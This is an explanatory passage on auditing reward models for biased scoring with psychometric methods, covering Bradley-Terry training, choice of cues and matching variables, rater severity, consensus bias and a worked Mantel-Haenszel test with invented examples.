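# Detecting biased scoring in reward models with psychometric methods for rater bias

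## Reward models as raters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers use people's choices between responses to train it to give higher rewards to responses people would prefer. They then use the reward to train a language model or to pick among its outputs. The reward can also rise with features other than quality, such as length, bullet points, a dialect, or phrasing typical of a particular model.

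Examiners have the same problem with human markers and test questions. Psychometrics, the field that studies educational and psychological measurement, has developed statistical checks for it since the 1960s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) recounts this history. Some checks detect score differences between groups of equal ability, and others identify markers who are harsher than their colleagues. Researchers have recently applied them to essay-scoring engines and to LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare responses. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on the scalar output of a reward model, so most of the evidence comes from similar kinds of scorer.

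### From preference pairs to a score

The usual reward model is a language model with one small extra layer. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take the network's internal state at the last token of the response and pass it through a linear layer with a single output. Each training example has a prompt x, a response y⁺ that an annotator chose and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

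P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 0.6 gives about 65%. The gap is in logits, the unit of the log-odds scale. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.69 when both responses in a pair have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two logits higher, and 2.13 when it scores two logits lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

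Developers use the resulting scores in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n selection, a system samples n responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the weights unchanged, so *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) classes best-of-n as a way of using more computation when the model is run. In data filtering, developers score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring share as training data.

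An LLM judge can do some of the work of a reward model, but it follows written instructions. For example, the judging prompt that Lambert reproduces from a well-known chat benchmark includes an instruction to ignore response length. A standard reward model has no such instructions, so an auditor has to infer its criterion from the training pairs and the scores.

### How a cue gets into the score

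Logistic regression gives weight to any feature that helps predict the outcome, whether or not it relates to quality. Response length is a familiar example. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a study of reward models for tasks that combine images and text, reports that the chosen response was the longer one 31.5% of the time in the POVID preference dataset, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V.

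Suppose a reward model's only input were which of two responses is longer. Its loss would be lowest when its predicted probability that the longer response is chosen matched the share of pairs in the data where it was. On RLHF-V, the model would give the longer response a bonus of log(0.678/0.322), or about 0.74 logits. The bonus would be about 0.40 on VLFeedback, and on POVID the longer response would get a penalty of about 0.78. All three figures treat every pair in which the chosen response was not longer as one in which it was shorter. A real reward model also uses many other features, and its weight on length depends on how much of the annotators' choices those features leave unexplained.

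A cue can also gain weight indirectly. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that traces reliance on spurious cues to two sources. The cue may appear more often in winning responses, or it may correlate with features that do make responses better. The correlation is harder to undo because the training pairs may not contain enough information to separate the cue from those features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature may be indistinguishable from a relevant one regardless of sample size. Collecting more pairs in the same way would therefore not distinguish them.

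### Bias and impact

A reward model can score long responses higher on average without being biased towards length. People often favour detailed responses, which tend to be longer, and users sometimes explicitly ask for long responses, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges.

In an invented example, twenty responses to one prompt explain how to appeal a parking fine. Eight of the ten long responses cover every step, but only two of the ten short ones do. Reward model A gives 3 points to a complete response and 1 point to an incomplete one. Reward model B does the same but adds half a point to long responses.

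| Average score | Long | Short | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, complete responses | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Model A, incomplete responses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model A, all responses | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Model B, complete responses | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Model B, incomplete responses | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model B, all responses | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Model A scores long responses 1.2 points higher than short ones on average, but it has no length bias, because more of the long responses are complete. Psychometricians call this kind of difference impact, meaning that the groups differ in the very thing the test measures. Model B has the same impact of 1.2 points plus a bias of 0.5. An auditor can detect that bias only by comparing long and short responses that are equally complete. Removing the full 1.7-point difference from model B's scores would penalise thorough responses.

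The difference that remains after matching on quality is called differential item functioning (DIF). Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the idea to a 1979 definition by Scheuneman, under which a test question is unbiased if people of equal ability in the relevant area have the same chance of getting it right, regardless of group. Model B shows uniform DIF because the half point is the same for good and bad responses. If only incomplete responses gained from length, the DIF would be non-uniform.

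The term "differential item functioning" (DIF) is deliberately neutral. Zumbo, writing on the history of these methods, explains that "item bias" had become politically charged and that the newer term also let researchers distinguish impact from bias. A DIF result shows a difference between matched groups, but researchers need to do further work to learn why it exists and whether it is unfair. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* lists several possible causes, including a question that also measures an unintended skill.

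In an audit of a reward model, the groups are responses with and without the cue. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) adopt a standard of this kind for length. They ask that length make no difference to the reward among equally correct responses, though the reward may still vary with length overall. This standard is easier to apply to school mathematics, their test case, than to open-ended writing, where someone first has to decide what counts as equal quality.

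### Examinees, items and raters

A test is meant to measure the ability of examinees through their responses to items, which are the questions. When the responses call for judgement, raters score them. Each of these sources of variation in a rating is called a facet. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) study hate speech ratings with three facets. Social media comments take the place of examinees, survey questions are the items, and language models are the raters. They use a many-facet Rasch model, which places all three facets on one logit scale.

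Severity is a rater's general tendency to score low, after allowing for the quality of what the rater scored. Agreement statistics can miss it completely. A correlation, for example, does not change when a rater lowers every score by the same amount. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges marked 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their severities spanned 219 points.

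Reward models fit into this vocabulary in two ways, and the choice determines what an audit can find.

| | Responses as examinees | Reward models as examinees |
|---|---|---|
| What the scale measures | Quality of each response | How well each model's choices match the labels |
| Item | The reward model, if the audit covers only one | A preference pair |
| Rater | The reward model, if the audit compares several | None; the annotators' label is the answer key |
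| Result on record | The reward, or the choice between two responses | Right if the chosen response gets the higher reward, otherwise wrong |
| Groups in a DIF test | Responses with and without the cue | Kinds of reward model, such as two model families |
| Question for the auditor | Does this model score responses with the cue differently from equally good ones without it? | Which models agree most with the labels, and which pairs are hard or mislabelled? |

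Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, treat the models as examinees. They tested 114 models, six of them reward models, on preference pairs and multiple-choice questions, then looked for items where stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official label. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled according to a reference built from strong language models' judgments. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high-scoring reward model, agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

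This arrangement works well for finding bad labels and unusual models, but poorly for finding a cue that raises every model's scores. If all the examinees score longer responses higher, pairs where the better response is longer will look easy and pairs where it is shorter will look hard, but the pattern of right and wrong choices won't identify length as the reason. An audit for a cue therefore has to treat the responses as the examinees.

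With LLM judges, the roles of examinee and item can be assigned differently. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) treats documents as examinees and five yes/no criteria as items, and an LLM judge decides whether each document passes each criterion. A standard reward model returns one number per response, so it has no separate criteria to use as items. Some reward models have separate outputs for attributes such as helpfulness, and an auditor could treat those outputs as items.

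### What the loss leaves undetermined

Human markers' scores usually have a fixed reference, such as a pass mark or a written description of each grade. The Bradley-Terry loss provides none. Take a reward model r and add to every score an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt, giving r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any pair of responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

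The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair. Adding one constant to all scores is the special case where c(x) is the same for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the result as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

How much a prompt-level offset matters depends on how the scores are used. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that it changes neither the accuracy on pairs nor the winner in best-of-n selection. Lamparth and colleagues note that it also doesn't change the best policy under the usual reinforcement learning objective, which penalises drift from the starting model. But it can change which responses survive data filtering. If two responses to prompt A score 1.0 and 2.0, two responses to prompt B score 1.5 and 2.5, and a developer keeps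 the top two of the four, one response to each prompt survives. Adding 2 to both scores for prompt B leaves the training loss unchanged, but both survivors then come from prompt B.

Raw rewards are therefore not guaranteed to be comparable across prompts. A 3 on a cooking question need not indicate a better response than a 2 on a legal one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, for six open reward models on the HelpSteer2 dataset, between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts, while human ratings showed practically no variation between the same prompts. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do vary by prompt, the researchers subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average reward and kept the top 30% of responses. These responses were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by raw scores. Trained reward models evidently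 carry some usable information about whole prompts, though the pairwise loss does not require it and an auditor cannot assume it.

The argument does not hold for three of those six models, which learned from ratings of single responses, because a loss that compares each score with a rating penalises a wrong offset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory also allows comparisons across prompts. In those comparisons c(x) no longer cancels, so only the overall constant remains free. The spread of the scores is never free in the same way, because doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities.

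The cancellation also removes severity from comparisons within a prompt. Write the score as a sum of parts, a simplification that real reward models will satisfy only roughly:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a(x) − s + d·z(x, y)

Here q is the part that reflects quality, a is the prompt's offset, s is the reward model's severity, z is 1 if the response has the cue and 0 if it does not, and d is the effect of the cue. For two responses to the same prompt the difference is

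r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = q₁ − q₂ + d(z₁ − z₂)

Severity and the prompt's offset both cancel in the difference between the two scores. A harsh reward model therefore picks the same best-of-n winner as an otherwise identical lenient one, and severity matters only when someone applies a fixed cut-off or mixes scores from several models. The cue's effect, d, stays in the difference whenever only one response has the cue. If the two responses are equally good, d is the only term left, and it is what an audit has to estimate. When d is 0.6 logits, the Bradley-Terry probability for the response with the cue is about 65% instead of 50%.

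## Choosing the cue and the measure of quality

Before running a test, an auditor has to collect responses, define the cue and choose a matching variable, which is the measure of quality held constant while the cue varies. The matching variable needs the most care because an error in it can make a fair reward model look biased or hide a real bias, and the auditor cannot detect the error from the reward model's own scores.

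### Several responses per prompt

Raw rewards may not be comparable across prompts, so the audit has to compare responses to the same prompt. A prompt is useful only if it has responses with and without the cue that are of about the same quality. Ordinary preference pairs seldom meet this condition, because an annotator has already judged one response better than the other. In the parking-fine example, the audit could not have matched long and short responses on quality if every long response had been complete and every short one incomplete.

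According to a comparison in *RewardBench 2*, four benchmarks supply more than two responses per prompt: RewardBench 2 itself, RewardMATH, RMB and the part of PPE that tests correctness. RM-Bench starts with pairs and expands them. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a language model rewrites each response in two plainer styles, which gives a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Each prompt then has six responses, with a better and a worse answer in every style.

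If most of the long responses come from one language model, length and that model's phrasing vary together, and an audit of length cannot separate their effects. The simplest remedy is to sample long and short responses from the same models. Another is to match responses on a propensity score, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017) do with test takers in *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?* They argue that researchers can attribute a difference to group membership only after balancing the groups on other characteristics, so they match test takers on the estimated probability of belonging to a group given those characteristics. For responses, the score would be the estimated probability of having the cue, given the topic and the model that wrote the response. It should leave out features that are part of the cue, such as the number of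 paragraphs in an audit of length, because matching on them would remove some of the effect under study.

### Defining the cue

Many cues are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sorts benchmark pairs by whether the preferred response has more or less of a feature, such as length or exclamation marks. Using the count itself keeps the size of the difference, but the auditor still has to decide how to express it. Adding 100 words to a 50-word response may affect the reward more than adding 100 words to a 950-word response, which is a reason to use the logarithm of length. A 200-word response is long for a question about a capital city but short for one about a legal dispute, which is a reason to measure length relative to other responses to the same prompt.

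Methods that compare two groups need a yes/no label, such as "more than 300 words". This threshold puts a 299-word response and a 301-word one in different groups. Dropping the middle third of responses gives a clearer contrast, but the result applies only to the extremes. Either way, the auditor should fix the threshold before looking at the rewards, because trying several and keeping the one with the most striking result will produce false findings.

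A dialect can't be identified with a simple count, so the responses have to be labeled by people who know the dialect or by a classifier trained on their labels. Labeling mistakes usually make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true one. If 10% of the responses in each group belong in the other and the mistakes are unrelated to the reward, a true difference of 0.5 logits will be measured as 0.4.

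Some studies use the social group associated with a text as the cue. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average rewards that eight reward models gave to different groups. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups, was above 70 for every model, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But a difference between averages can be entirely impact, as it was for model A in the parking-fine example. A social-group label is also a poor substitute for a dialect label, since people in the same group write in different ways.

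### Finding cues nobody has named

An auditor can test only the cues on their list, and benchmark designers tend to list the same few. The RM-Bench benchmark covers length and Markdown. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that in coding tasks, one reward model strongly preferred responses that contained only code, which the benchmark does not cover. The paper suggests that reward models may also favour stock phrases such as "think step by step".

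*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a short program that returns yes or no for any text. A second language model checks the programs, and the method merges near-duplicates. The remaining programs run on every example. A statistical test, corrected for the number of patterns tried, then identifies the patterns associated with a label, and each association must hold again on held-out examples.

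Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2. The table lists some of the patterns they found. An odds ratio of 6.39 means the odds of rejection were 6.39 times as high for responses with the pattern as for those without it.

| Subset | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
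| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise IF | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

These figures describe the benchmark's labels, because the search did not use a reward model. Ravuru and Srivastava write that the method recovers known reward-model biases, but the results do not show this. In Focus and Ties, long responses tend to be rejected, so a reward model that favoured length would do worse on those subsets. In Safety, an apology is often part of a refusal, and refusing may be the correct response. A pattern can therefore predict the label because it is part of what makes a response good.

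The UNMASK experiments on text classifiers, which had a model to test, show that patterns in the labels do not always affect a model's predictions. In each of two film review datasets, the search found ten patterns, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty patterns were common enough to test by having a language model edit them out of the text. None of these edits significantly changed the classifier's predictions. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while the classifier RoBERTa relied on only six.

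An auditor can still reuse the programs as candidate cues, run them on a new set of responses and test them against a reward model's scores after matching on quality. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model instead, generating possible explanations for the scores that RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, gave to 50 pairs of responses. Filtering and grouping these explanations left six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. A sample of 50 pairs can suggest cues but is too small to measure them. With either search, the auditor should test the cues on new prompts, because the patterns a search selects are partly due to chance in its sample.

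UNMASK's programs can detect only features that a short piece of code can check for, so they miss broader differences in style or topic. When they find no cues in a subset, as happened with Precise IF, the subset may still have some.

### The matching variable

The results of an audit can depend heavily on the matching variable. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) treated 81 language models as examinees and the prompts in HarmBench, a safety benchmark designed to elicit harmful behaviour, as items. They looked for prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models performed differently despite having the same overall tendency to refuse. They found 13 when they matched models on a single score for all 398 prompts, but only one remained when they matched on separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce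 copyrighted text.

The responses and the test were the same both times. The single score had combined abilities that did not always go together. Direct and embedded scores correlated at 0.79, but copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Two models with equal totals could therefore have different strengths. Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that the 12 missing differences were spurious. The narrower scores come from the same prompts as the test, so they may have absorbed real differences between the developers.

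Quality in a reward model audit combines several properties, such as accuracy and completeness. If the auditor matches responses on accuracy alone and longer responses are more complete, a reward model that rewards completeness will appear biased towards length. If the quality measure itself gives credit for formatting, the audit may miss a bias towards formatting. The auditor therefore has to decide which qualities the reward model ought to reward before choosing how to measure them.

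| Matching variable | Cost | Bias it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable correctness | Low, but only for tasks with an answer key or automatic tests | Ignores differences between two correct responses; mistakes in the key |
| Human ratings | High; several raters per response | Differences in severity; any preference for the cue that raters share |
| Consensus of other scorers | Low; mostly computing time | Any bias that most of the panel shares |
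| Total over rubric criteria | Moderate; someone writes the criteria and a person or LLM judge applies them | Criteria that responses with the cue meet more easily; the judge's own biases |

Correctness is the best measure when it covers everything the auditor means by quality. A unit test, for example, checks whether code works, regardless of the response's length or dialect. But correctness usually has only two values, and correct responses can differ in other ways. A long solution to a mathematics problem may explain each step where a short one gives only the answer. If explanation counts as quality, the score difference that remains after matching on correctness will include some impact, meaning a real difference in quality.

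### Human ratings and their errors

Human ratings can cover any kind of response, but they take a lot of work. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item, from each model and each team of human evaluators, were too few for many common metrics. An LLM judge with a rubric is a cheaper alternative. RAND, a research organisation, reports that its best judge did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-expert human graders and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. The judges' average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points.

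Human raters also differ in severity. If the harsher raters score more of the long responses, the ratings will understate the quality of those responses. The auditor will then match the long responses with short ones that are actually worse, so a fair reward model will appear to favour length.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tried to remove such differences from a well-known dataset of 6,312 ratings of news summaries, covering 639 articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Fifteen trained raters scored them from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for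 factual accuracy. These values are low partly because raters often gave the top score.

The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model with summaries, criteria and raters as the facets. The analysis accounted for both severity and centrality, a rater's tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback rose above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters who scored one of these two models were severe, and one of them rarely used the ends of the scale.

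Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, and the new ranking is less certain than the evidence of rater differences. They had to fit a separate model for each of the nineteen sources because the data did not allow them to estimate a single model that included source as a facet. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparing quality estimates across sources relies on assumptions about how the scales line up. An auditor who wants corrected ratings for matching should plan for one joint fit, with several people rating each response and assignments mixed so that chains of shared responses connect all the raters.

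In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of model to 36,400 human ratings from DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations. They found differences in rater severity, and problems with the rating scale that agreement statistics may also miss.

Neither correction can remove a preference that all the raters share, because a rater model estimates each person's severity relative to the others. Niu and colleagues warn that raters can be highly consistent while sharing systematic biases, and *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes the same point about ratings of online comments. Length is an obvious candidate for a shared bias, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* leaves open whether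 human preferences are independent of length. If raters give long responses a bonus that the auditor considers undeserved, a reward model with the same bonus will pass the audit.

### Why a consensus hides shared bias

Matching on the average score of several other reward models requires few resources and works for any prompt, but the auditor first has to put the models' scores on a common scale. In an extreme example from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the average size of an occupational bias was 26.975 in one reward model's units and 0.002 in another's, largely because the scales differed.

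A common scale doesn't remove a bias that the reward models share. Suppose four reward models score a long and a short response of equal quality. Three add 0.5 logits for length and the fourth adds 0.2, so the panel's average bonus is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.425 logits.

| Reward model | True length bonus | Bonus relative to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
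| 3 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.225 |

Model 4 has the smallest bias, but in the audit it appears biased against length by 0.225 logits. Adjusting for this would raise its bonus from 0.2 to 0.425. The other three models look almost fair. Using the median instead of the mean increases the error. The median bonus is 0.5, so models 1 to 3 appear to have no bias and model 4 appears to be off by −0.3. Leaving each model out of its own comparison group also gives −0.3 for model 4. These relative figures measure how much the models disagree, and the bias they share cannot be calculated from the four models' scores alone.

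Scorers share errors in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine LLM judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), found that combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of their flaws but did not eliminate it, because the models often shared systematic errors. Many reward models learn from overlapping preference data, so adding more of them to the panel may provide little independent evidence.

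### Rubrics, purification and anchors

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, such as "names the deadline for the appeal" and "contains no false statements", and the total over these criteria can serve as the matching variable. A long response has more room to meet criteria that, like the first, require something to be present. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which such criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Longer responses to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but did not meet more of the criteria that require something to be absent. Some of this difference arises because longer responses are more complete. But if a judge gives credit for a passing mention, the total also rewards length itself, and an audit that matches on the total will underestimate a reward model's length bias.

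Unlike a single rating, a rubric lets the auditor test the criteria against each other. The auditor usually matches responses on their total score and checks whether any one criterion favours the long ones. But a biased criterion also affects the total. Andrich and Hagquist (2012), in *Real and Artificial Differential Item Functioning*, showed that real DIF in one item then creates artificial DIF in the opposite direction in the others.

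Among responses that meet exactly three of five criteria, the five pass rates must add up to 3 in both the long and the short group. If 80% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones pass one biased criterion, the pass rates for the other four must add up to 2.2 in the long group and 2.6 in the short group, which average 55% and 65%. The four other criteria then appear to be biased against length by 10 percentage points on average, even though they are fair.

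To purify the total, the auditor matches on all the criteria, tests each one, removes those that show DIF, recalculates the total from the rest and tests again. Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, recommend dealing with one item at a time, starting with the largest DIF. They applied this to eight questions about health complaints that 11,068 Swedish school students had answered. A single round of tests found DIF between boys and girls on five questions. They split the most affected question into separate versions for boys and girls, tested again, and repeated this until no DIF remained, which took four splits. Two of the original five questions, on backache and sleeping difficulties, no longer showed DIF, while a question on irritability that had not shown DIF in the first round now did. The estimated gap between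 boys and girls fell from 0.58 to 0.36 logits.

Alternatively, the auditor can match only on anchors, which are items the auditor assumes are unbiased. Both approaches are partly circular, since the auditor needs unbiased items to identify biased ones. The choice of reference can also change the result. Luppescu's *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined* gives a case in which different reference points make different items appear to have the largest DIF.

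Purification therefore works only if most items are fair. Halpin (2025) reports in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* that the standard two-stage version fails to control false positives once about a quarter of the items are biased in the same direction. Halpin's method needs no anchors. It estimates the difference between the groups from the items whose estimates agree and treats the rest as outliers, which works if fewer than half the items have DIF. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the anchors in advance.

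The panel of four reward models fails both of Halpin's limits, and every member is biased in the same direction. Purification would first remove model 4, which is furthest from the mean. The remaining three agree perfectly, so the procedure would stop and match on a consensus that still includes the full bonus of 0.5. A panel or a rubric needs at least one anchor that the auditor has independent reasons to trust, such as a set of responses with verified answers. In an audit of a single reward model, purification cannot be applied to the model's output, because each response has only one score.

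### Random error in the matching variable

Even a matching variable with no bias contains random error, which can produce a false bias by itself. Its reliability, R, is the share of the variation in the ratings within each group that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose the average long response is better than the average short one by an amount D, and take one of each with the same rating, x. Part of any rating is luck, so the best estimate of a response's true quality lies between its rating and the average for its group:

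estimated quality = R·x + (1 − R)·(group average)

The first term is the same for both responses. The second differs by

(1 − R)·D

The long response is therefore likely to be slightly better than the short one, despite their equal ratings. With R = 0.7 and D = 0.5 logits, the remaining gap is (1 − R) × D = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 logits. A reward model that responded only to true quality would score the long response 0.15 logits higher, and this difference would appear in the audit as length bias. The calculation assumes that ratings are equally reliable in both groups, that ratings are linearly related to quality, and that one unit of quality adds one logit of reward.

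The false bias has the same sign as the real quality gap. Long responses are often better, so this error tends to exaggerate a preference for length. For a cue that goes with poorer responses, such as spelling mistakes, it exaggerates the penalty. Scoring more responses only makes the false result more statistically significant.

Averaging more ratings per response reduces the false bias. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k ratings has reliability kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁), where R₁ is the reliability of one rating. If R₁ is 0.4, the reliability rises to 0.73 with four ratings and 0.90 with fourteen. With D at 0.5, the false bias falls from 0.30 with one rating to 0.14 with four and 0.05 with fourteen.

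Random error and bias in the matching variable can also offset each other. If the reward model adds d for the cue and the ratings add m, the audit will on average report

d + (1 − R)·D − R·m

With R = 0.7, D = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the two errors are +0.15 and −0.14. They nearly cancel, so the audit is almost exactly right by accident, and more reliable ratings would make it less accurate.

An auditor who knows the reliability can correct for the random part by matching on estimated quality instead of the raw rating, which is equivalent to subtracting (1 − R) times the gap between the groups' average ratings. That gap is D + m because it includes the ratings' bonus for the cue, so the corrected result is d − m. If a reward model adds 0.5 logits for length and the human ratings used for matching add 0.3, the auditor would measure a bias of 0.2, however many people rated each response.

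## Testing one reward model for a cue: differential item functioning

Once the auditor has responses with and without the cue, and a measure of their quality, they can test whether the cue changes the score. Psychometricians have three standard tests for this: the Mantel-Haenszel test, logistic regression and SIBTEST. They developed these tests for questions with right and wrong answers, so all three normally work on an outcome with two values. For a continuous reward, the auditor can use an ordinary regression instead.

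The three standard tests all need a matching variable, and the 2026 review *Differential Item Functioning* warns that none of them can make up for a bad one. A school test with many questions provides a total score to match on, but a reward model does not, so the measure of quality has to come from another source. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a method for single-question surveys that needs only the answers and each person's group, but advises against it when a scale with several questions is available.

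Nobody appears to have published a DIF test of a scalar reward model, so the worked examples below are invented and the published applications involve other kinds of scorers. The closest study is *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests whether a reward model's confidence in preference pairs changes when the text is perturbed. It compares each pair with its own perturbed version, whereas a DIF test compares different responses of equal quality.

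### Comparing odds within quality bands

Suppose an auditor uses human ratings to sort responses into three quality bands, each with 100 long and 100 short responses. Each prompt also has a fixed reference answer, and the reward model's score for that answer is the cut for responses to the prompt. A response's score and the cut both include the prompt's offset, so comparing them removes it.

| Quality band | Long, above | Long, below | Short, above | Short, below | Odds ratio |
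|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| Middle | 65 | 35 | 50 | 50 | 1.86 |
| High | 85 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 1.89 |

In the low band, the odds of being above the cut are 40/60 for long responses and 25/75 for short ones, which gives an odds ratio of 2. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one common odds ratio. Call the four counts in band k, in the order of the table, A, B, C and D, and their total N. Then

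α = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N) = (15 + 16.25 + 10.63) / (7.5 + 8.75 + 5.63) = 1.91

A value of 1 would mean that length makes no difference at equal quality. To test this, the auditor works out how many long responses would be above the cut in each band if length were irrelevant. Since half the responses in each band are long, the answer is half of all those above the cut, or 32.5, 57.5 and 80. The actual numbers are 7.5, 7.5 and 5 higher, a total excess of 20. The test statistic is

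χ² = (|total excess| − 0.5)² / ΣV = 19.5² / 31.3 = 12.1

where V is the variance of each band's count under chance. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 2,000 audits.

Three bands are coarse enough that, if long responses are better on average, they will also tend to be slightly better than the short ones in the same band. That part of the difference is impact. With a normally distributed quality measure, three equal bands remove about 79% of a small gap between the groups' averages, five remove 90% and ten remove 96%. If the gap were worth 0.5 logits, three bands would leave about 0.1 logits of false bias. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) uses ten ability bands to analyze about 42,000 school test questions.

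The auditor can also group responses by both prompt and quality band, since the formula works even when the groups are very small. A group affects the result only if it contains both long and short responses and both outcomes.

### The delta scale and the size classes

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 · ln(α) = −2.35 × 0.649 = −1.53

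Testers call the group they expect to have an advantage the reference group and the other the focal group. Here long responses are the reference group, and a negative delta means that the result favours them. The standard error of ln(α) is the square root of

Σ[(A·D + α·B·C)(A + D + α(B + C)) / N²] / (2 · [Σ(A·D/N)]²) = 0.033

which is 0.182, so the standard error of delta is 2.35 × 0.182 = 0.43.

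ETS sorts results into three classes, as Maeda and Lu describe:

| Class | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Negligible | Size of delta below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B | Intermediate | Everything between A and C |
| C | Large | Size of delta at least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 |

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates the two boundaries into probabilities. If the reference group has a 50% chance of success, the focal group has about a 39% chance at a delta of −1 and about a 35% chance at a delta of −1.5. On the log-odds scale, the boundaries are 0.43 and 0.64.

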